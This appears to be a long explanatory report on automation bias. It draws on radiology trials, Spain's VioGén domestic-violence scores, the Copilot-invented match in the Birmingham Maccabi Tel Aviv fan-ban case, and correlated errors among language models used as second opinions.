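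### Experience helps, but unevenly

Experience reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology study and reduced the damage from wrong advice in the mammogram experiment. Other studies suggest that experience can protect people almost completely. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases. Each case included a cancer risk supposedly estimated by an AI. For each case, half of the trainees saw a sensible estimate, and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

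Trainees in their first three years made the correct decision about what to do next 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was sensible and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 decisions) to 48% (12 of 25). Trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, did about equally well with either kind of estimate, at 90.7% and 89.3%. When the AI was wrong, the senior trainees' confidence in it fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while the junior trainees' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

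*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern when nine readers examined real brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63.3% normal without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% normal with or without the AI.

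These results seem to conflict with those for the very experienced radiologists who read mammograms with the imaginary AI and did badly when it was wrong. The difficulty of checking may explain part of the difference. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave the trainees written findings rather than images, and a 10% cancer risk is plainly wrong beside a description of an obvious tumour. The mammogram readers had to judge a real image, and a wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step away from the right one. The groups are also tiny. A hospital can reasonably expect its senior staff to catch more errors than its juniors, but it can't assume that they will catch nearly all of them.

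### Rejecting advice that is right

Experiments have also long documented the opposite failure, in which people reject a model that forecasts better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a person should make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and paid them for accuracy. Participants who had watched the model work, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster.

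A radiology societies' statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, treats algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias. One person can show both. A dispatcher who has never seen the tool fail may follow its advice without checking it, then ignore the tool for a month after it makes one absurd error. In both cases, the dispatcher's response doesn't depend on whether the advice about the current caller is right.

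*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. So the experience that protects a senior radiologist from bad advice may also lead her to reject good advice, and an experiment that includes only wrong advice can't show this.

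Under-reliance is one plausible explanation for the disappointing result of a trial that Sánchez describes. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 would have scored much higher if they had recognised when it was right, but the trial didn't measure why they failed to do better. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked poor questions and never received it.

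In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people's reliance on AI changes with their experience of it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

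The participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft, so the curve may look different for nurses or police officers. If it applies to them, a short introductory course could move sceptical staff to the point where people trust AI too much. To find out, an organisation would have to test its staff on some cases where the AI's advice is right and some where it is wrong, because a survey would show higher trust in the tool whether or not that trust was excessive.

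### Evidence from working clinics

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the errors, so the results show that people can be misled but not how often this happens in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against a large effect. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before their appointment, and it sent the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

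The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had received PreA's report from notes by doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in five parts of the notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans. When patients used the chatbot alone, consultations became 29% shorter, falling from 4.4 minutes to 3.1, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

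Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that PreA didn't change the doctors' decisions wholesale, but much weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' notes in about two thirds of cases and clearly disagreed in only a few per cent. In most of the rest, the doctor left the diagnosis blank. If an AI usually reaches the same diagnosis as a doctor would, a doctor who copies it will write notes that look ordinary. A handful of dangerous errors among 2,069 patients would hardly affect the comparison. The doctors also spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is enough to pick up a suggestion but not to test it.

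A large screening trial shows more clearly that the benefits can outweigh the effects of automation bias. Sánchez reports that the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI didn't mark them, but with its help they still found more cancers than two radiologists did without it. A hospital that rejected this kind of support because of the experiment with the imaginary AI would probably miss more cancers.

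### VioGén and the officers who accept its scores

Since 2007, Spain's police have used a system called VioGén to score the risk of domestic violence. After a woman reports a partner or former partner, an officer answers about 35 questions about matters such as injuries, weapons, threats, the man's jealousy and the woman's circumstances. A formula weights the answers and puts the case in a risk category. Until 2025 the categories were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The category determines the minimum protection and how soon the police must reassess the case. In 2019 the Interior Ministry added a second scale for homicide, because the signs that a man will kill differ somewhat from the signs that he will hit again.

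The formula is much simpler than a language model, but officers face the same choice of accepting or changing its output. They have been able to raise the category but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, found that officers kept the automatic category in 95% of cases. Eticas worked from outside the system, using public documents and interviews, but *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024), in The New York Times, reports a similar figure from officials.

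Officers' high rate of agreement with the tool doesn't show by itself whether they are thinking. It helps to compare that rate with how often they should have disagreed. According to ministry figures in the Times investigation, about 8% of women in the negligible category and 14% in the low category reported being harmed again. An officer who could see the future would therefore have raised the risk level in roughly one in ten of these cases, more than officers actually did. Real officers can't see the future, and some of the women whose risk level they raised would have been safe anyway. The figures make over-reliance plausible, but they don't show how many of the later attacks had warning signs that an officer could have noticed.

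### Deaths among women rated at low risk

The Times reported that 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. These two categories also contained 83% of the 92,000 active cases, so they accounted for a smaller share of the killings than of the cases, which suggests the score has some predictive value.

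| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases | 83% | 17% |
| Share of the 98 killings | 56% | 44% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives 0.67 for the lower categories and 2.6 for the higher ones, so a woman in the higher categories was about four times as likely to be killed as one in the lower categories. This figure is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different periods. It probably understates how well the score separates the two groups, since women in the higher categories get more police protection, which should prevent some killings.

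Killings are so rare among these cases that even a much better score would leave some deaths in the low categories. The 247 killings amount to about 15 a year. Imagine 100,000 women, of whom 15 will be killed in the next year, and a score that puts 12 of the 15 in a high-risk group of 20,000. The other 80,000 women are rated low, and three of them will be killed:

3 ÷ 80,000 ≈ 1 in 27,000

For the high-risk group the figure is about 1 in 1,700, so almost every woman in it would survive the year too. The police could protect the last three women by changing the threshold only if they treated all 80,000 as high-risk, which would leave fewer officers for the 12. Officers can't find those three, however carefully they check the score, unless they know something the form doesn't cover. A death in a low-risk category is a miss, but it shows over-reliance only if the available evidence would have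 led a careful person to a different judgement.

Some cases look much more like over-reliance. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. According to the Times, the judge refused it, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

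The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police assessment, but gave it weight by citing its score while a visibly injured woman was asking for help in person. Knowing how the case ended makes the warning signs look clearer than they may have looked that day, and many other women with similar injuries survived. Still, choking is a well-known warning sign of later homicide, and the judge could have asked about it without an algorithm.

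To measure over-reliance across the whole system, the police could have officers rate a random sample of old files without seeing the scores. If they gave higher risk ratings than the original officers did to the women who were later attacked, but similar ratings to the other women, the score had probably been suppressing good judgement. A count of deaths by risk category can't show this, even with many years of data.

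The ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in 2025. It removed the negligible category, so every woman who reports violence is now rated at least low risk and the police have to follow up her case. This is a sensible change, because 8% of the women in that category reported further harm. But it doesn't make officers more likely to question a "low" rating, and unless the police add staff, the extra follow-up will leave each officer less time to do so.

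## How an unchecked AI output becomes an official finding

A nurse who accepts a wrong alert at least knows that software produced it, but people reading a report may not know that someone copied part of it from an AI. They see a sentence under the name of a hospital or police force and judge it by how much they trust that institution.

### How summaries drop doubt

James March and Herbert Simon described the general process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion and has to rely on whoever drew it. March and Simon pointed out that this gives the person who drew the conclusion a lot of influence over the decision.

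Take an invented example in which a hospital board wants to know whether a certain drug pump has ever killed a patient.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Engineer's note | "The chatbot found no recorded deaths. I couldn't open the database it cited." |
| Department's summary | "No recorded deaths found." |
| Board paper | "The pump has a clean safety record." |

Each writer has shortened the previous version in a fairly ordinary way, and nobody has lied. But the board will probably assume that somebody searched the records, when the engineer had only a chatbot's sentence about them.

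Organisations couldn't function without summaries, and most of what they leave out deserves to go. The trouble is that small doubts add up across a document. If a report makes eight statements, each 90% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance that all eight are right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Such a report more likely than not contains an error, although any single statement in it looks safe enough to print without a caveat.

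### Why each signatory relies on the others

When several people sign a report, each can easily rely on the others to check it. The author expects her superior to catch any mistakes, and the superior assumes that she checked everything before sending it. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the same problem in security at nuclear sites. He argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe, partly because the people who run one safeguard relax when they know about the others.

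Suppose a careful reader catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Three equally careful readers who work independently together miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. If each relaxes and catches only 30%, together they miss 0.7³, or 34%, which is worse than one careful reader. The three do better than that one reader only if each catches more than about 42% of errors.

Relying on colleagues to check a document is reasonable if one of them actually did. A chief constable who personally rechecked every sentence would have no time to run a police force. But a signature rarely shows what the signatory looked at.

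British police face a version of this problem with facial recognition. The software compares a face from a source such as a shop camera with custody photographs and proposes possible matches, which officers must then confirm through other enquiries. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, by HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand this. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, investigators sometimes acted on a possible match without corroborating it. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. The findings don't show how many wrongful arrests followed, and the inspectors also considered the searches a valuable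 way to identify suspects and missing people quickly.

### The invented match in Birmingham

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters in the ground. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the city council had barred them on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, which had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police. Such groups bring together the council, the event's organisers and other local bodies to discuss public safety.

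*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the police's part. Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, set out his preliminary views in this letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | A West Midlands officer asks Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
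| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally, with one known discrepancy |
| 10 October | A senior commander writes to the group's chair and includes inaccurate statements |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that away fans get no tickets |
| 24 October | Police give the group a written report that includes the invented match |

The advice of 16 October drew heavy public criticism. The chair then asked the police for a written report, which the group would use for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. A member of the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

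According to Cooke, the police hadn't yet told the advisory group about the invented match when it gave its original advice. The match may still have had an indirect influence, because he writes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. He doesn't say in his letter when the Copilot search took place. Once the match was in the report, it could also have helped keep the ban in place when the group met again.

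Anyone who looked up West Ham's old results could have found the error. But some of the report's material never went through the force's intelligence structure, whose job includes validating such material. The commander in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. Cooke adds that another commander wrote it and the most senior level of the force approved it. The chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and seems to have trusted the police to provide it.

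The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, accepts that the advisory group wouldn't have wished to second-guess the police, but criticises it for failing to challenge claims about Amsterdam, because those events were a matter of public record. This looks a lot like Sagan's problem, with each reader counting on an earlier check that, in this case, hadn't fully happened. But we don't know what the signatories were thinking. Some may have read the report carefully and believed it because it matched what they expected.

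### The other seven errors

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the match to AI.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match |
| 5,000 police officers deployed in Amsterdam | 1,200, according to Dutch commanders |
| Over 200 travelling fans linked to the Israeli Defence Forces | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact |
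| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One reported assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
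| Several Dutch officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |

The figure of 5,000 may have come from a human mix-up. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers to West Midlands Police, but were referring to a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee. Either way, the advisory group received a misunderstanding or a guess presented as fact.

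The October report described the fans as "apparently intentionally targeting" Muslim communities. Within a month, the force had also dropped the word "apparently", writing to the Home Affairs Committee on 21 November that the fans had "deliberately targeted" them. The Dutch police later contradicted the claim.

All seven of these errors made the visiting fans or the earlier disorder look more dangerous. If errors were equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, all seven would exaggerate it less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). This is only a rough estimate, because Cooke's list is a selection and several of the errors may share a source. The pattern fits his conclusion that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, affected the force's assessment. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the force's recommendation.

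The Home Affairs Committee agrees with the police that the match was high-risk, and it cites intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". A force can exaggerate its evidence and still be right that people might get hurt, but if it misjudges who is likely to attack whom, it may protect the wrong people.

### How far AI contributed to the ban

The Home Affairs Committee attributes more to AI than Cooke does. According to its report, the letter of 10 October, sent six days before the group's advice, contained some information from an AI search. Confidential evidence also indicated that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. The committee doesn't say exactly which claims in the letter these were.

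A review by the UK Football Policing Unit described the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" for recommending a ban, which makes it harder to say confidently that AI played no part. If Copilot supplied part of that assessment, it may have made the police more certain or more persuasive.

There is also good evidence that the police were heading towards a ban before the letter. By 9 October the group's chair was already asking for a clearer rationale for their preference for no away fans. Cooke says the force changed its position after the meeting with the Dutch police and a review of official Dutch reports. The oral briefing on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies, although he thinks the commanders would have had them in mind.

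Politics may have mattered too. Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation* quotes the committee as saying it couldn't conclude "with any confidence that the decision was not politically influenced". Some councillors on the group had campaigned against the match. Because the ban had so many other possible causes, the case is weak evidence that AI led to it, but much stronger evidence that the force had no reliable way to stop an invented fact before it reached the people who relied on it.

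To work out how much AI contributed, an investigator would need to know when staff ran each search, what Copilot answered, and what the commanders already believed. The force's poor records make this harder. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away, and accounts of the meeting differ. The problem extends beyond this force, since the Archives and Records Association's *Urgent action needed on police records* refers to an "ongoing list" of forces criticised for poor record keeping. AI searches could be easier to trace than conversations because software can save every question and answer automatically, but somebody still has to disclose that there was a search.

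### The chief constable's denials

Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs on 1 December 2025 that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force didn't use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to them that the error had come from Copilot. He apologised and said that, based on advice, he had honestly believed his earlier answer.

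The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford hadn't intentionally misled it. Nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. But the MPs had asked him specifically about AI in December, and they thought his failure to find out showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Uncertainty disappeared from his answers in the same way it had from the report. Somebody gave him an explanation, and he repeated it to Parliament as fact. Saying "We don't yet know where the claim came from" would have been more accurate and less embarrassing.

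The MPs also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would give whoever used it a reason to keep quiet. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. That may prevent some errors, but it gives anyone who still uses AI for this work an even stronger reason to hide it. The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, takes a more promising approach for advisory groups by having members declare where they used AI, so the next reader at least knows which sentences to doubt.

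### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a common way of assigning blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control room light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

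In Birmingham, the person closest to the AI output was a member of police staff who researched intelligence for the match. The IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police misconduct, alleges that this person took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating the staff member for possible gross misconduct. It is also investigating Guildford and a senior officer who led work on the report for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It hasn't decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

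So far, Elish's idea fits this case rather badly. The staff member had no control over how Copilot produces its answers, but could have looked up the match or told colleagues where the claim came from. If the use of Copilot was unauthorised, the force hadn't imposed the tool on anyone. Blame has also extended to more senior people. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* quotes the watchdog's head as saying that both those who prepared the report and those who delivered it had to ensure it was true.

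The fit would be closer if only the staff member faced discipline, or if the investigation found that the job left no time for checking. Personal consequences may also differ from formal blame, because serving officers and staff can still lose their jobs, while Guildford has already left his. He retired in January, two days after Cooke's letter, and Wood (2026) reports in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that he left with almost £60,000.

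Elish's argument helps explain why Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is largely absent from accounts of the case. Who appears to be at fault depends partly on what each inquiry examines. The IOPC investigates people who work for the police, so it will rule on whether an employee should have checked Copilot's answer, not on whether Microsoft should have made invented answers easier to spot. Cooke assessed how well the force worked as an organisation, and he criticised its command structure and record keeping.

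Blame can also shift from people to the AI. Police officers chose what to put in the report and approved it, but a headline about an "AI hallucination" can give the impression that software got the match banned. If the force treats the episode as a Copilot problem, it may fix the one error in eight that Cooke traced to AI and leave the habits that probably produced most of the others.

Elish's warning applies more strongly to people who have to use AI and have little time to question it. If a hospital leaves a nurse no time to check each score and then blames her for missing an error, it is blaming her for a problem caused by its own staffing. To judge fairly, an investigator should ask whether the person knew that the information came from an AI and had the time and authority to reject it. The Birmingham staff member seems to have known where the claim came from, and could at least have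 flagged it. The advisory group had the authority to reject the police report, but there is no sign that anyone had told its members about Copilot.

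## How adding AI changes the chance of a missed danger

Hospitals and dispatch centres usually give AI advice to people who are already watching for danger, reasonably expecting the two together to miss less than the person would alone. Whether they do depends heavily on how the person responds when the AI raises an alert and when it doesn't. Simple algebra shows that the same nurse and tool could together miss 1% of dangerous cases, or 19%.

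### A formula for misses

Take only the dangerous cases, and let

- a be the share that the AI misses,
- h be the share that the person would miss working alone,
- s be the chance that the person accepts the AI's silence and treats the case as safe,
- f be the chance that the person accepts an alert and acts on it.

When the person doesn't accept the AI's output, she judges the case herself. We assume for now that her errors are independent of the AI's, so she is no more likely to miss a case when the AI has missed it.

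A danger can slip through in two ways. The AI may miss it, and the person then either accepts the silence or looks for herself and misses it too. Or the AI may raise an alert, which the person dismisses before failing to see the danger herself. Adding the two gives

miss rate = a[s + (1 − s)h] + (1 − a)(1 − f)h

Suppose the AI and the person each miss 10% when working alone.

| How the person uses the AI | s | f | Miss rate |
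|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every alert, never trusts silence | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Accepts alerts and silences 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Acts only if she and the AI both see danger | 1 | 0 | 19% |

In the middle row, the AI makes no difference. Whenever s and f are equal, the formula simplifies to s × a + (1 − s) × h, a weighted average of the two miss rates, so the result can't be lower than the lower of the two. If the AI missed only 5%, this nurse would miss 6%, which is less than she misses alone but more than the AI misses.

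The numbers are invented, and the formula gives the nurse the same chance of accepting the AI's advice however ill the patient looks. A real nurse presumably questions the AI more often when the patient looks ill, so she may do better than the formula predicts.

The approach comes from reliability engineering. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied people who read mammograms with a computer that marks suspicious areas. They used separate reader miss rates for cancers the computer had marked and cancers it had missed. A clinical trial usually gives one figure for the reader and computer together, often on a set of images with far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. With separate figures, a hospital can at least estimate what would happen with its own patients or a better computer.

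They also pointed out that the computer can help a reader notice a spot, but she still has to decide whether it is cancer. If she overlooks 10% of cancers and misjudges 10% of those she notices, she misses 19% in all. Adding a computer that independently overlooks 10% would cut the share overlooked to 1%, but her total would fall only to about 11%, because she would still misjudge 10% of the cancers she notices.

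### Rescued cases and dropped cases

The formula is easier to use in a rearranged form:

miss rate = h + s × a(1 − h) − f × (1 − a)h

The first term covers dangers the person would miss alone. The second covers dangers she would have caught alone but misses because the AI was silent, and the third covers dangers she would have missed alone but catches because of an alert. The AI lowers the chance of a missed danger only if its alerts help her catch more dangers than its silence causes her to miss.

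If the AI and the person are equally good at spotting dangers, the number only the AI spots equals the number only she spots. The AI therefore helps only if she follows its alerts more often than she accepts its silence, meaning that she dismisses a danger she spotted because the AI gave no alert. If she misses 10% of dangers and the AI misses 20%, she has to follow its alerts more than 2.25 times as often as she accepts its silence for the AI to help. If the AI misses only 5%, she could always accept its silence and still miss fewer dangers than she would alone, provided that she follows about half of its alerts.

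A course that only tells staff to trust the tool more will probably raise both s and f. That helps if the tool is better than they are, but not if it is equally good. False alarms may well do harm by reducing trust in alerts. A nurse who has just dealt with forty false alarms may ignore the next alert, yet still be reassured when the tool gives none.

People may miss a danger because a computer didn't mark it. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 British readers to judge 60 sets of mammograms with computer marks. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the computer had missed. The readers detected only 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether the images were simply too hard, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers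 without the marks. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest where the computer had failed. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers themselves.

The small eye-tracking study of British screening readers allows a rough estimate of s. Its readers found 71% of the unmarked cancers without the AI and 39% with it. If they would have found 71% whenever they judged an image for themselves, then

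s = (0.71 − 0.39) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.45

They behaved as if, just under half the time, they had taken the lack of an AI warning to mean there was no danger, though the figure could be very different at other clinics.

A high s may reflect a heavy workload rather than too much trust. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide the real cause and lead to remedies, such as training, that don't address it.

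### The price in false alarms

Following every alert while never trusting silence looks like the obvious choice, since it cuts misses from 10% to 1%. But the person then acts whenever either she or the AI suspects danger, so she also acts on the false alarms of both. If each wrongly suspects 5% of safe cases, independently of the other, the combined rate is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The imaginary dispatch centre takes 100 life-threatening calls and 9,900 others. The tool misses 10% of the life-threatening calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Suppose a call-taker working alone has the same error rates.

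| Who has to suspect danger | Misses among 100 | False alarms among 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Either the call-taker or the AI | 1 | 965 |
| The call-taker alone | 10 | 495 |
| Both | 19 | 25 |

Acting when either the call-taker or the AI suspects danger catches nine more dangerous calls than relying on the call-taker alone, but it adds 470 false alarms, or about 52 for each extra catch. As with a lower alert threshold, whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each false alarm. Requiring both to agree can also be useful, mainly where the response is itself dangerous, as when police send an armed team to a house.

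### Common-cause failure

All of these figures assume independence, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the person also misses half of the dangers that the AI misses. Even if she follows every alert and never trusts silence, the miss rate is then

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

instead of 1%. The AI still halves her misses, but an organisation that had counted on a tenfold improvement gets a twofold one.

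Even when the AI doesn't influence the reader, both can miss the same cancers more often than chance would predict. Strigini and colleagues explain that some mammograms are hard for both, because a faint tumour is difficult for either to detect. The overlap can also be smaller than chance would predict. They suggest that software could be very useful if it is especially good at detecting the cancers people overlook, even if it does much worse on most others.

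Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose two AIs and a supervisor all judge emergency calls from the same written transcript. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous calls, all three miss only 0.1%. But if the transcription software drops a word in 1% of dangerous calls and makes the text look harmless, all three fail together on those calls, and the total rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fourth reader of the transcript would lower it only to 1.01%. Having one of the three listen to the recording instead would help far more.

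The classic experiment on independence comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming threat, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

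Each version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake without speaking to each other. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

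These were students writing one fairly short program. Knight and Leveson argued against calculating the benefit of several versions by multiplying their failure rates, but they didn't conclude that several versions are useless. Multiplying assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at the very high reliability such software needs. By the rule of three, showing that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases without a joint failure.

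### How often language models share errors

A hospital that buys its second opinion from a different AI company may still have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

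Two models, one sold by Google and the other by Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer would have gained almost no variety by using both.

Some of this agreement may arise because a question has one tempting wrong answer that people would pick too, but shared errors can outvote a right answer whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them.

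Researchers often express shared error as a number of independent opinions. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the average of their errors varies as much as it would with

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With no correlation this is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to AI "judges", models that choose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied it to rough numerical estimates.

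| | Average correlation | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, made from five freely downloadable models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The last row follows from the published correlation and suggests that repeatedly asking the same model provides almost no check on its answers to this kind of question. Results are similar for models that interpret images. *Hidden Clones* (2026), using a somewhat different calculation, found that 17 such models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

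The second row is the most worrying for a buyer because these were strong models from three competing companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the questions, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, two models that each miss 10% of dangers would both miss about 6%, compared with 1% for independent errors.

Correlations between pairs of models can also hide the worst case, in which every model misses the same danger. For example, three models might each judge four dangerous calls in each of two cities. In the first city, each model misses a different one of the first three calls, and all three miss the fourth. In the second, a different pair of models misses each of the first three calls, and no model misses the fourth. In both cities, every model misses two calls and every pair shares one miss, so comparing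 pairs would show no difference, even though only the first city has an emergency that all three models miss.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 hard mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, which is about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few of those problems might have errors in the answer key. Shared failures limit any system that picks one of the models' answers, such as by voting, because no model gave the correct answer on these problems.

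None of these experiments involved patients or emergency calls, where models may share more or fewer errors. An organisation can find out by running both models on old cases with known outcomes and counting the dangerous cases that both missed.

### Using a second AI as the check

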